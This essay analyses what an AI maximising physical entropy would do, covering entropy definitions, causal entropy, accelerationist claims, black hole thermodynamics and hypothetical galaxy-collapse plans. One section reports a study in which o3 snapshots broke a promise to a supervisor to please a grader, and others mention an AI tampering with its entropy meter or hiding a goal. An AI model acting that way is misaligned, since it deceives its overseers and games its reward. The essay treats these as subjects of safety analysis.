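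Entropy measures how many arrangements fit a system's large-scale state, so its value depends on how that state is defined. Physicists call this choice a coarse-graining. For example, suppose a box holds half a mole of neon-20 on one side of a partition and half a mole of neon-22 on the other, and the gases mix when the partition is removed. The entropy rises by N ln 2 (about 4 × 10²³), where N is the total number of atoms, if the large-scale description distinguishes the two isotopes, but stays the same if it treats both simply as neon.

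A general definition makes the choice explicit. If a coarse-graining sorts all the arrangements into groups, p_x is the probability that the system is in group x, and V_x is the size of that group, then the observational entropy is

$$S = -\sum_x p_x \ln p_x + \sum_x p_x \ln V_x$$

*Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses three coarse-grainings for different physical situations. One tracks a small system and the energy of its surroundings, another tracks how energy is spread through space, and the third tracks the energy levels of the whole system. An AI told to maximise entropy would have nothing to do if the coarse-graining were as fine or as coarse as possible. If every group holds a single arrangement, the entropy of an isolated system never changes, and if one group holds every arrangement, the entropy is already at its maximum.

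Some physicists treat entropy as a measure of an observer's ignorance. *What Is a Macrostate?* objects that on this view an ice cube melts when somebody becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) gives the example of a room with a battery-powered heater that may be on or off, and nobody knows which. After ten minutes, an observer who thinks both equally likely would calculate an entropy between the values for a hot room and a cold room, but the room's real entropy is one of those two values. An AI that measured entropy by its own ignorance could raise its score by deleting its record of whether the heater was on.

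*Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015) argues that the choice of coarse-graining is not arbitrary, because the variables that matter are the ones through which a system interacts with its surroundings. This criterion works well for a steam engine but not for the universe as a whole, which has no surroundings. The paper also argues that different coarse-grainings correspond to different subsystems, so an AI would still need to know which subsystem to use. The choice of coarse-graining affects the second law less than it affects the numerical values. *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (2025) derives a version of the law for each level of resolution an observer might have, although observers with different resolutions can find different amounts of wasted work.

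So "maximise entropy" is an incomplete instruction. A designer would have to specify a coarse-graining and a date, because an AI maximising entropy for next year would act differently from one maximising it for the very distant future. The AI would probably destroy stars whichever choices the designer made. In the neon example, the two physicists' values differ by about 0.7 per atom, whereas a large black hole adds so much entropy for every atom it absorbs that the AI would favour black holes under any sensible coarse-graining.

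### Is anything definable also desirable?

The last step of Tegmark's argument rests on a list of quantities that he thinks physicists could define. The list includes entropy, the share of all matter in the form of a given organism, such as humans, the ability to predict the future, the universe's computing capacity and the amount of consciousness in it. Maximising the share of matter in human form would not guarantee that anyone had a good life. The amount of consciousness comes closest to a suitable goal, but Tegmark points out that by that measure ten billion people in unbearable pain would rank above nine billion happy ones.

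This step is the strongest, but it rests on a search that has failed so far, not on proof that the search must fail. Tegmark rejects entropy as a goal because, without gravity, maximising it leads to a uniform, unchanging universe. With gravity, the outcome is different but no more attractive.

The argument also assumes that somebody writes the goal down, which was a natural assumption in 2014. The developers of today's language models train them on human writing and then on scores for their answers, without writing a formula for the final goal. Developers who work this way have less reason to choose a goal because it is easy to define.

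### Four quantities called entropy

People use "entropy maximisation" for at least four different things, and only some of them are dangerous to stars.

An agent that maximised thermodynamic entropy, as defined above, would care about the total. The rate of entropy production is how fast that total grows. Burning a kilogram of wood releases about 16 million joules, which at room temperature adds roughly 4 × 10²⁷ to the entropy of the surroundings. The total is the same whether the wood burns in an hour or a minute, but the rate is 60 times higher if it burns in a minute. An agent that maximised the rate at every moment might use up its fuel at once, while one that maximised the total might save its fuel for a larger project.

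Causal entropy concerns the future. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, defined it by counting the paths a system might follow over the next stretch of time τ, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving out Boltzmann's constant, it is

$$S_c = -\int \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

where x(0) is the present state and the integral runs over every path x(t) that starts there. The value is high when many different futures are open. They then imagined a force pushing the system towards states with more open futures:

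$$F = T_c \nabla S_c$$

where T_c sets the strength of the push.

In their simulations, this force moved a particle to the middle of its box, where it was farthest from the walls. A cart swung its hanging pole upright and balanced it, because other positions take less energy to reach from there. In a third simulation, a disc too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc stuck inside. Two discs in separate compartments pulled on a string together, as if they had learned to. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that keeping options open might be a general physical basis for intelligent behaviour.

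Four simple simulations are limited evidence for so broad a claim, and all four depend on an accurate model of every possible future. The physicist Bert Kappen objected in *Comment* (2013) that if random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, they spread out the possible paths equally from every starting point, so causal entropy is the same everywhere and the force is zero. Walls that cut off some paths may explain the particle in the box, but it is harder to see how they would explain the cart. Researchers still use the idea. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes groups of simple agents that form spatial patterns when each tries to keep its own options open.

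The fourth quantity is the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Left to itself, a program may settle too early on an action that happened to work. Designers can add a small extra reward for variety:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha H_t\right], \qquad H_t = -\sum_a \pi(a\,|\,s_t)\ln \pi(a\,|\,s_t)$$

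Here r_t is the ordinary reward at step t, π(a|s_t) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s_t, and α sets the size of the bonus. With four possible actions, H is 1.39 if the program picks among them evenly, 0.17 if it picks one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, and zero if it always picks the same one. The calculation doesn't involve heat, so a program could receive the largest possible bonus while the temperature of the world stayed the same.

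Suppose an agent controls a spacecraft near a black hole. If it maximises thermodynamic entropy, it should steer the craft into the hole, then send in everything else it can find. An agent that maximises the rate of entropy production might do the same, for the burst of entropy this would produce.

An agent with causal entropy as its goal would stay away from the black hole. Nothing inside can last longer than about 0.15 milliseconds before reaching the centre, so if the agent looks an hour ahead, falling in rules out almost every future it has. An agent rewarded only with the entropy bonus would also stay away, provided that it adds up future bonuses. It would collect a total of 1,386 from a thousand evenly random choices, but only 14 if it fell in after ten.

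This does not make causal entropy a safe goal. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a program for the board game Othello that learned to increase its own available moves and reduce its opponent's. A powerful agent whose goal was to maximise its options might treat people as opponents. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presented Wissner-Gross's theory as an account of how a world-dominating superintelligence could arise. Such an agent would have good reason to seize stars, but also to keep them burning, because they would be its fuel.

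### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationists appeal to thermodynamic entropy and the rate at which life produces it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google's parent company and then founded a computer hardware firm, writes under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with the claim that physics exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. On this account, life copies itself because more living things use up free energy faster, and intelligence is a quicker way to find more of that energy. Markets and companies are part of the same process, so governments that try to control new technology from above are working against it.

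In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon calls life "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy", and says that people produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass. The comparison is limited but fair, since a resting person gives off about 7,000 times as much heat per kilogram as the Sun. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a grander claim, that the movement is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Andreessen and Ellis (2025) were still discussing the movement's thermodynamic roots in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*.

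None of this calls for an AI that maximises entropy. The stated aim is for civilisations to convert free energy "to utility at grander and grander scales", with no definition of utility. The notes present entropy as a sign that growth is in line with nature. Verdon wants consciousness to spread to the stars, in machines if necessary. He also expects conscious minds to have a thermodynamic advantage over unconscious ones, but the notes offer no evidence for this.

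### What dissipative adaptation predicts

The physics behind the claim comes from Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a collection of particles in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, while an outside force that varies over time does work on them. Starting from state A, they asked whether the particles are more likely to end up in state B or state C. They derived

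$$\ln\frac{P(A\to B)}{P(A\to C)} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \Delta\ln R + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

where each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C. Ω is the number of arrangements that count as the final state, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. R is the chance of going back to A under a reversed force, which is higher when few barriers lie in between. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, divided by kT (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature), and Φ grows with how much that heat varies from one attempt to the next.

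The accelerationists' phrase "exponentially favours" comes from Ψ. All else being equal, an outcome whose Ψ is higher by 5 is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. England and his colleagues illustrate this with a particle that can hop left or right over barriers of equal height. An outside force makes the left-hand barrier and the state beyond it rise and fall rapidly together. When the particle hops left, it usually does so while the barrier is low, so it drops into a state that is also low and loses the difference in energy as heat. If the original barrier is ten times kT, a hop to the left is 148 times as likely as one to the right when the barrier is lowest, and about 27 times as likely averaged over a full cycle.

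But everything else is rarely equal. Perunov and colleagues say that the equation does not predict that the outcome with the highest average dissipation is the most likely, because that outcome may also have large fluctuations. Disorder and barriers can matter more than average dissipation or fluctuations. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes the idea as still somewhat controversial. Crooks's relation, on which the equation is based, compares a path only with the same path run backwards, so it does not show that a path which absorbs a lot of work is more likely than a completely different one from the same starting point.

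*Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) tested the idea on 20 simulated particles that could form and break springs between them, in roughly 10³⁹ possible patterns. An outside force shook one particle at a fixed frequency. When stretched springs were harder to break, the network settled into patterns that vibrated in tune with the shaking and absorbed more energy than random ones. When stretched springs broke more easily, as most chemical bonds do, the patterns that absorbed the most energy broke apart, and those that remained absorbed less than random ones would have. England's theory can account for both results, but it cannot be used to predict which one will occur without the details of the springs.

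The LessWrong author dr_s raised a more basic objection in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. England's derivation needs an outside force that supplies useful energy. A shaker supplies it to a dish of bacteria, and the Sun supplies it to the Earth. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy, so the theory gives no reason to think that the universe tends towards a future full of civilisations.

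An accelerationist could reply that civilisations live in only parts of the universe, and that energy from stars drives most of the parts that matter. The essay accepts that most subsystems probably meet England's conditions, but denies that this helps the accelerationist's case. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Mercury is lifeless, yet it receives and dissipates about as much solar energy as the Earth does. Over the long run, life changes how light becomes heat but has very little effect on how much entropy is produced.

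A natural tendency towards an outcome also doesn't mean that anyone ought to pursue it. High infant mortality was natural for a long time, and people were right to resist it. Dr_s adds that the universe's preference cannot be very strong if people can choose whether to follow it, since someone thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to fall.

### How an AI could come to have this goal

Someone might deliberately give an AI the goal of maximising entropy, either because they take accelerationist slogans more literally than they were meant or because they want to cause as much destruction as possible. They would then need a measure of physical entropy that a machine could learn from. No instrument measures the entropy of a galaxy, so the designer would need either a model that calculates it or sensors that estimate entropy nearby. De Blanc warned that an agent whose goal is a signal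 may try to manipulate the signal. An AI trained to get high readings from an entropy meter might take over the meter, which would be bad for anyone in its way but would give the AI no reason to turn matter into black holes.

A badly chosen proxy is more plausible. Someone who wants civilisation to grow might reward an AI for the amount of energy that civilisation uses, because the two have usually risen together. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts and a 100-megawatt electric heater both add about 2.4 × 10²⁸ to the entropy of their surroundings every second. An AI scored only on energy use would have no reason to prefer the data centre, and heaters are cheaper. Managers make a similar mistake when they judge programmers by how many lines of code they write. The damage depends on what the proxy measures. An AI that maximised energy use per year would build power stations. It would start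 collapsing stars only if its score counted the total entropy of everything within reach.

The goal might also form in training without anyone choosing it. Machine learning systems often learn to pursue something that merely coincided with success during training. One game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

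Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models make this kind of substitution by learning to aim for high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates their answers, at the expense of what users or developers want. High-scoring answers are usually also what users and developers want, so the researchers separated the two by training two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing a task, and the other that it rewards honesty. They then put both copies in a situation where finishing the task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.

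The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training. The size of the trend varied considerably between tests, and the effect could differ in a finished model with safety training.

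This is good evidence that training can move a model towards something its developers did not intend. But the models learned to follow things that were closely tied to their scores, and physical entropy is not. The chips that run a language model give off almost the same heat whether its answer is right or wrong, so training cannot reinforce an interest in heat. A grader that preferred long answers would lead to more heat, but the model would most likely just learn to write at length. Designers do reward one kind of entropy, through the entropy bonus, but this only makes a model's choices more varied.

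Researchers have found no evidence that any AI system has acquired, or is acquiring, the goal of maximising physical entropy. A system could in principle hide such a goal. Højmark and colleagues note that their method does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. That other aim could be anything, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be maximising entropy.

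## Why maximising entropy leads to black holes

An AI that wanted as much physical entropy as possible would look for the process that gets the most entropy out of each kilogram of matter. In 1972 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that black holes must have entropy in proportion to the area of their event horizons, because otherwise anyone could destroy entropy by throwing hot gas into one. Stephen Hawking fixed the exact amount two years later, when he calculated that black holes give off faint heat. For a hole of mass M that does not spin, the entropy is

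$$S = \frac{4\pi G M^2 k}{\hbar c}$$

where G is the gravitational constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. A hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k.

The Sun has far less entropy, roughly 2 × 10⁵⁸ k. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) uses a range of 11 to 21 k for each proton or neutron in a star like the Sun, which contains about 1.2 × 10⁵⁷ of these particles.

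Its light will carry away more than that. Light with energy E and temperature T has an entropy of

$$S = \frac{4E}{3T}$$

so the same energy has more entropy when it is colder. The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules in ten billion years. At the temperature of its surface, that light has an entropy of 2 × 10⁶³ k. If dust absorbed all of it and gave it out again at 30 kelvin, the figure would be 4 × 10⁶⁵, and at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, 4 × 10⁶⁶. The Sun's later life as a much brighter red giant brings the total to about 10⁶⁷ k. A black hole of the same mass still has ten billion times as much.

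The reason is that black holes are extremely cold. Adding energy to a body raises its entropy by the energy divided by the temperature, and a black hole's temperature is

$$T = \frac{\hbar c^3}{8\pi G M k}$$

A black hole of one solar mass has a temperature of 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin. *How greedy is the Universe?* (Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia, 2026) compares a black hole of 100 million solar masses with dust that absorbs starlight and re-emits it at 35 kelvin. A joule produces about 6 × 10¹⁶ times as much entropy in the black hole as in the dust. A black hole gets colder as it gains mass, so each kilogram adds more entropy than the one before, and the total entropy grows with the square of the mass.

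Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy or detected the heat that Hawking predicted, and physicists still disagree about what the microscopic arrangements of a hole are. They have tested a related prediction, Hawking's theorem that the total area of the horizons cannot shrink when two holes merge. *GW250114* (2025) describes a merger that two American detectors recorded in January 2025, in which the final horizon had a larger area than the original two combined. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025) reports this result at 3.7 or 4.8 standard deviations, depending on the method. This is good evidence that horizon area, like entropy, does not decrease, but it does not test how much entropy the formula gives for a hole.

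### Why gravity favours clumping

A gas has more entropy when its atoms have more space and when they move faster. When a gas fills a room, its atoms gain space without losing speed, so its entropy rises. This is why people usually associate high entropy with an even spread. In a cloud large enough to hold itself together by gravity, gravity slows the atoms as they spread, so spreading no longer raises entropy without limit.

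Clumped matter usually has less entropy than spread-out matter, as Wallace (2009) shows in *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology*, although many writers conclude the opposite. When a cloud contracts, its atoms speed up, which raises their entropy, but the smaller volume lowers it by more. The cloud can still contract because it radiates heat, and the radiation gains more entropy than the cloud loses. Half of the gravitational energy released by the contraction is radiated, and the other half speeds up the atoms. The cloud therefore gets hotter as it loses energy, so it radiates more and contracts further. This continues until something holds the matter up, such as nuclear fusion in a star or the stiffness of very dense matter in a dead star.

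Black holes are an exception, because the collapsed object has most of the entropy. Wallace imagines two or three solar masses of iron scattered through a box 100 light-years wide. Iron releases no energy by fusion, so nothing interrupts the collapse until the matter becomes a neutron star, a ball of neutrons a little over 20 kilometres across. By then about a tenth of the mass has turned into radiation, which fills the box at around 100 kelvin and has an entropy of about 7 × 10⁶⁷ k. The star's entropy is about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller. Adding enough iron to push the star over its maximum mass makes it collapse into a black hole with an entropy of nearly 10⁷⁸ k. (Wallace's printed figure is about ten million times higher, but the formula for black hole entropy gives the lower one.) The black hole is so cold that it then absorbs almost all of the radiation.

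Matter or radiation spread evenly can have more entropy than a black hole if the volume is large enough. If the Sun's entire mass turned into radiation, it would have to fill about a billion times the volume of the observable universe to match the entropy of a solar-mass black hole. For matter confined to any smaller region, collapse raises entropy much more.

### Growing bacteria or throwing away their food

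Living things produce entropy as they grow, and their numbers can double very quickly. In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, dr_s asks whether this could ever make up for the advantage of black holes. On an estimate by Jeremy England, an *E. coli* bacterium produces roughly 3 × 10¹¹ k of entropy when it grows and divides. The new cell needs at least its own weight in food, about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. Dropping a small mass m into a hole of mass M adds

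$$\Delta S = \frac{8\pi G M m k}{\hbar c}$$

Dropping that much food into a black hole of one solar mass adds 10³² k of entropy, more than 10²⁰ times what the bacterium produced. Further generations of bacteria do not change this, because every new cell needs its own food, which would also have produced more entropy if dropped into the hole. The bacteria would produce more entropy only if the hole were lighter than about six billion kilograms, the mass of the Great Pyramid, and astronomers have never found a black hole anywhere near that light.

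Dr_s also calculates how long bacteria would have to multiply to produce as much entropy as is in all the stars inside the cosmic event horizon, the limit of the region that can ever affect us. They would need 223 doublings, or about three days at full speed, and by then they would weigh roughly as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. A single black hole of six solar masses has the same entropy as all those stars.

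### One large hole beats many small ones

Because entropy grows with the square of the mass, it matters a great deal how an AI divides matter among black holes. The Milky Way's stars have a combined mass of about 60 billion Suns. Treating them as 60 billion copies of the Sun gives these totals:

| Arrangement | Entropy |
|---|---|
| The stars as they are | 10⁶⁹ k |
| All the light they will ever emit, at 2.7 kelvin | about 10⁷⁸ k |
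| A separate black hole for each star | 6 × 10⁸⁷ k |
| The black hole already at the galaxy's centre | 2 × 10⁹⁰ k |
| All the stars in one black hole | 4 × 10⁹⁸ k |

The galaxy's central black hole has a mass of about 4.3 million Suns. Turning every star in the galaxy into its own black hole would produce only 0.3% of the entropy that this one already has. If the Sun fell in whole, it would add 9 × 10⁸³ k, nearly nine million times the entropy it would have as a separate black hole. If all the galaxy's stars fell in, the last one would add 1.3 × 10⁸⁸ k, twice the entropy of all the separate black holes combined.

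A real maximiser would therefore put everything into one black hole. At 60 billion solar masses, it would be about as heavy as the heaviest known black holes, with a horizon about 1,200 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. Adding the galaxy's dark matter, an unseen substance that outweighs its stars by more than ten to one, would raise the total entropy to about 10¹⁰¹ k. But dark matter barely responds to anything except gravity, so it would be very hard to collect.

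An AI that had already made many black holes could raise entropy further by merging them. Two equal holes that merged without losing any mass would end up with twice their combined entropy. Real mergers lose some mass as gravitational waves, and *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (Maor, Kephart and colleagues, 2008) cites simulations in which the loss is up to about 10%. Even with a 10% loss, the entropy rises by about 60%, or 40% after allowing for the final hole's spin. The AI would gain little by controlling the final plunge. According to Physics World's *Physicists find unexpected connection between black hole mergers and thermodynamics*, a 2026 study found that mergers between non-spinning holes end within a few percent of the maximum entropy that their energy and angular momentum allow.

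Maor and colleagues conclude that a universe optimised for entropy would have far fewer black holes than ours, but very large ones. Putting all the matter of the observable universe into one black hole would give an entropy of 8 × 10¹²⁰ k.

Estimates of the current entropy of the universe's black holes are far lower, and they disagree. Egan and Lineweaver put the total for the giant holes at the centres of galaxies at 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ k, while Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, get about 9 × 10¹⁰¹ k. Because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, any such estimate depends heavily on the rarest and heaviest holes. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the combined mass of these holes, which Izaurieta and colleagues take to be about 420,000 Suns in each cube of space 3.3 million light-years on a side. That much mass could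 have so little entropy only if most of the mass were in holes of about two million Suns, but Profumo and colleagues counted only holes of more than ten million.

### How an AI could collapse a galaxy

A gas cloud would produce far more entropy by collapsing into a black hole than by forming stars, but nearly every cloud forms stars. Izaurieta and colleagues compare the two outcomes for a cloud of 100,000 solar masses. A single black hole would have an entropy of 10⁸⁷ k, while stars would produce 3 × 10⁷⁰ k, even counting ten billion years of their light at 30 kelvin. Clouds form stars because gas that cools well fragments into small clumps. A cloud can collapse into one large black hole only if something stops it from cooling. Izaurieta and colleagues liken this to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best next step and so can miss the best final result. An AI that planned ahead could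 keep the galaxy's remaining gas warm until it collapsed in one piece.

Most of the galaxy's ordinary matter is already in stars, however, and few of them are heavy enough to collapse into black holes on their own. In Egan and Lineweaver's account, stars of up to eight solar masses end as white dwarfs, dense cinders about the size of the Earth, and those of eight to 25 solar masses end as neutron stars. Stars of 25 to 42 solar masses explode and leave black holes with only part of their mass, while those above about 42 may collapse directly and keep most of it. Bramante and Raj (2024), in *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, calculate that white dwarfs will eventually make up about 90% of the mass of the galaxy's dead and failed stars, and black holes less than 1%. They also propose that a type of dark matter could gather inside white dwarfs and collapse them over about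 100 trillion years. There is no evidence that this type exists, and it would produce billions of small black holes, whereas fewer, larger ones would have more entropy.

An AI could drop stars into the black hole at the galaxy's centre instead of making them collapse, but each star would first have to lose almost all of its orbital speed. The Sun, 26,000 light-years out, circles the centre at about 230 kilometres a second. Sunlight pushes so weakly that even if mirrors sent all of it in one direction, stopping the Sun would take about 11 billion years, which is longer than the Sun will keep shining steadily.

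A jet of the star's own gas would work faster. If machines threw out 7% of the Sun's mass at 1% of the speed of light, the recoil would stop the Sun in its orbit. This would take 7 × 10⁴¹ joules, about as much energy as the Sun emits in 55 million years. The Sun would then fall to the galaxy's centre in about 40 million years. A typical red dwarf is so dim that slowing it with its own light would take billions of years. Machines that could fuse its hydrogen directly would need less than a thousandth of that fuel, but nobody knows how to build them. An AI could also save energy by steering stars past one another, since a close pass can send one star inwards and the other outwards.

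The stars in the galaxy's disc have more than a thousand times as much angular momentum (the amount of rotation, which a closed system cannot lose) as a single black hole of their mass could hold. Some matter would therefore have to escape in any case, as jets or outgoing stars, to carry away the rest, so the total of 4 × 10⁹⁸ k is an upper limit on the entropy from the stars.

The hole also limits how fast it can take in gas. As gas spirals in, it becomes hot and shines, and the light pushes back on the gas behind it. At the rate where the push balances gravity, called the Eddington limit, a hole's mass grows by a factor of e (2.72) about every 50 million years. Growing from a mass M₁ to a mass M₂ therefore takes

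$$t = 50\ \text{million years} \times \ln\frac{M_2}{M_1}$$

or 480 million years to go from the central hole's present mass to 60 billion Suns. At present the hole is nowhere near this limit. Maor and colleagues put its intake at a few millionths of a solar mass a year, and at that rate the galaxy's stars would last it about 2 × 10¹⁶ years.

A black hole can grow faster than the Eddington limit allows by swallowing whole stars. The central hole would tear the Sun apart before swallowing it, and about half of the gas would fly off. But tidal forces at the horizon are weaker for a heavier hole, and one of more than about 100 million solar masses would swallow a star like the Sun intact. An intact star gives off hardly any light as it falls in, so radiation pressure doesn't push back the next one. The central hole could reach 100 million solar masses in about 160 million years at the Eddington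 limit, and after that its growth would depend only on how fast stars arrived.

Self-copying probes moving at half the speed of light could reach every star in 200,000 years, a negligible part of the total time. The whole project would probably take a few hundred million years with fusion engines on the dim stars, or several billion if each star's engine had to run on that star's own light. The larger uncertainty is whether anyone could steer billions of stars at all, although nothing in known physics forbids it.

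### Black holes evaporate

The heat that Hawking predicted slowly carries away a black hole's mass. An isolated hole lasts for about

$$t \approx 2\times10^{67}\ \text{years} \times \left(\frac{M}{M_\odot}\right)^3$$

where M☉ is the mass of the Sun. The single hole made from the galaxy's stars would last for about 5 × 10⁹⁹ years. It could not even begin to shrink until the universe had cooled below the hole's own temperature, since until then it would take in more radiation than it gave out.

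A black hole loses its entropy as it evaporates, but Egan and Lineweaver explain that the entropy of the outgoing radiation makes up for the loss. On a simple estimate, the radiation has about a third more entropy than the hole had. The hole turns its mass into radiation so cold and thin that producing it without a hole would require an enormous volume of space. An AI that cared about entropy at the very end of time would value black holes as a way to produce this radiation.

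### If the cosmic horizon counts

The cosmic event horizon poses a greater problem for the scenario. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and if that continues, light that sets out today from beyond this horizon, about 16 billion light-years away, will never reach us. In 1977 Gary Gibbons and Hawking assigned this horizon an entropy using the same area rule as for black holes. Egan and Lineweaver put it at 2.6 × 10¹²² k, and Profumo and colleagues at 2.99 × 10¹²² k. Both figures exceed the combined entropy of all black holes in the observable universe by at least 18 orders of magnitude.

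When matter crosses this horizon and is gone for good, the horizon grows. Once the universe is nearly empty, the gain is

$$\Delta S = \frac{Mc^2}{T_{\text{horizon}}}$$

and the horizon's temperature is only about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. One star like the Sun would add 6 × 10⁹⁹ k by leaving, which is more than the whole galaxy would have as a single black hole. All of the galaxy's stars would add about 4 × 10¹¹⁰, roughly a trillion times as much as that hole.

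If this entropy counts, collecting the stars is the wrong strategy. Gravity holds the Milky Way together against the expansion of the universe, so the AI would have to scatter the galaxy by throwing its stars out or turning them into light. That would be just as destructive but would leave no giant black hole.

There are reasons to leave the cosmic horizon out of the entropy count. Every observer has a horizon centred on their own position, so a star that has crossed ours is still at the centre of its own, and an AI would need to know whose horizon to enlarge. Profumo and colleagues point out that the horizon would change or might not exist if dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, faded. Egan and Lineweaver offer two ways of counting entropy that both satisfy the second law. One follows a fixed quantity of matter as space expands and ignores the cosmic horizon, while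 the other includes the horizon and whatever is still inside it.

Izaurieta and colleagues use this choice to argue against the idea that the universe has a goal of producing entropy. The universe produces entropy mainly through collapse under one accounting method and mainly through expansion under the other, but a real goal should not depend on how entropy is counted. Their objection does not apply to an AI, because its designers or its training could settle on either method, and the AI would then maximise entropy as that method counts it.

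### Which version of the goal produces the scenario

The date at which entropy is measured matters as much as how it is counted. If the cosmic horizon is included, the universe is already close to its maximum entropy. By Izaurieta and colleagues' figures, the horizon has about nine-tenths of the entropy it will ever have and gains another 5 × 10¹¹¹ k each year. Ejecting all of the galaxy's stars would add only as much as the horizon gains on its own in less than four weeks. The final value depends only on dark energy, so an AI that cared only about the end state would have no reason to act.

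Without the cosmic horizon, an AI could still make a lasting difference, but a smaller one than one would expect from the table of arrangements. Egan and Lineweaver expect the black holes at the centres of galaxies to reach about ten billion solar masses in the distant future without intervention. One such hole has an entropy of 10⁹⁷ k. Left alone, many of the Milky Way's stars would drift out of the galaxy and never reach the hole. Gathering all 60 billion solar masses of the galaxy's stars into one hole would produce about 36 times as much entropy.

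An AI that maximised only this final total would not need to hurry with the Milky Way, because gravity will keep most of the stars' remains in orbit for far longer than the universe's present age. It would have some reason to hurry towards other galaxies before the expansion of the universe put them out of reach, because two galaxies in one black hole have twice the entropy of two separate holes. An AI that maximised the sum of each year's entropy, or the entropy at a particular date, would try to raise entropy early.

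| What the AI maximises | Its best plan for the galaxy |
|---|---|
| Entropy a century from now | Burn whatever fuel is nearby |
| Entropy a billion years from now, without the cosmic horizon | Start moving stars to the central hole at once |
| Entropy added up over all years, without the cosmic horizon | The same, as fast as possible |
| Entropy at the end of time, without the cosmic horizon | Fetch nearby galaxies first, then feed everything to one hole |
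| Entropy at a set date, with the cosmic horizon | Scatter the stars or turn them into light |
| Entropy at the end of time, with the cosmic horizon | Nothing |

The nearest known black hole is about 1,560 light-years away, so an AI with a deadline of a century could not reach one. The familiar scenario, in which an AI promptly sets out to collapse the stars, belongs to the second and third rows. It requires a goal that includes the entropy of black hole horizons but not that of the cosmic horizon, covers at least several hundred million years, and gives some weight to when the entropy rises.

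## What resources each scenario would destroy

Both scenarios would destroy resources, meaning free energy and usable matter that some agent can get at. What counts as a resource therefore depends on the agent. The hydrogen deep inside the Sun is fuel for a civilisation that can lift it out and fuse it, but ours can use only the sunlight. Neither scenario can destroy mass or energy, because physical processes conserve energy and mass is a form of energy. If an AI fed the whole galaxy to one black hole, the hole would weigh as much as everything that fell in, less whatever escaped as radiation. Grey goo and its waste gases would likewise weigh as much as the forests and air that went into them.

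Free energy shrinks whenever entropy rises. If a process produces entropy ΔS, an agent loses the chance to do an amount of work

$$W_{\text{lost}} = kT_0\,\Delta S$$

where T₀ is the temperature of the coldest surroundings that can take the agent's waste heat. For a kilogram of wood burning in the open at room temperature, the loss is 16 million joules, which is all the energy the wood had. An agent that could send heat into deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, would lose only about 1% as much, because it could still run an engine on the warm air.

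### What grey goo leaves behind

Freitas's replicators would leave up to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of diamond-like machines. A later civilisation could use them as raw material or burn them for about 33 million joules per kilogram, roughly the same as good coal. The energy the goo had already used would be gone, but this is a small loss. All living matter holds about 10²³ joules, which the Earth absorbs from sunlight in ten days. At today's rate, plants would need only a couple of decades to store that much.

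However, no plants would be left to do it, and the permanent loss would be the information in living things. Suppose there are ten million species, each with a billion letters of DNA. At two bits per letter, their genomes hold 2 × 10¹⁶ bits. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that clearing one bit of memory takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Clearing enough memory to hold all these genomes would take at least 6 × 10⁻⁵ joules at room temperature, enough to lift a mosquito a couple of metres. A later agent could easily supply that energy, but it would not know the DNA sequences unless somebody had kept copies.

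Self-copying probes that surrounded a galaxy's stars with collectors would waste the stars' light without making their fuel run out any faster. A star burns at a rate set by its mass and composition, whatever is in orbit around it. In a million years, the probes would waste 0.01% of the light the Sun emits in ten billion years, and a much smaller share for a red dwarf, which can shine for trillions. Somebody could then melt down the collectors and use the star, but they would first have to get rid of the probes, which would use any salvage equipment as raw material, or wait for them to break down.

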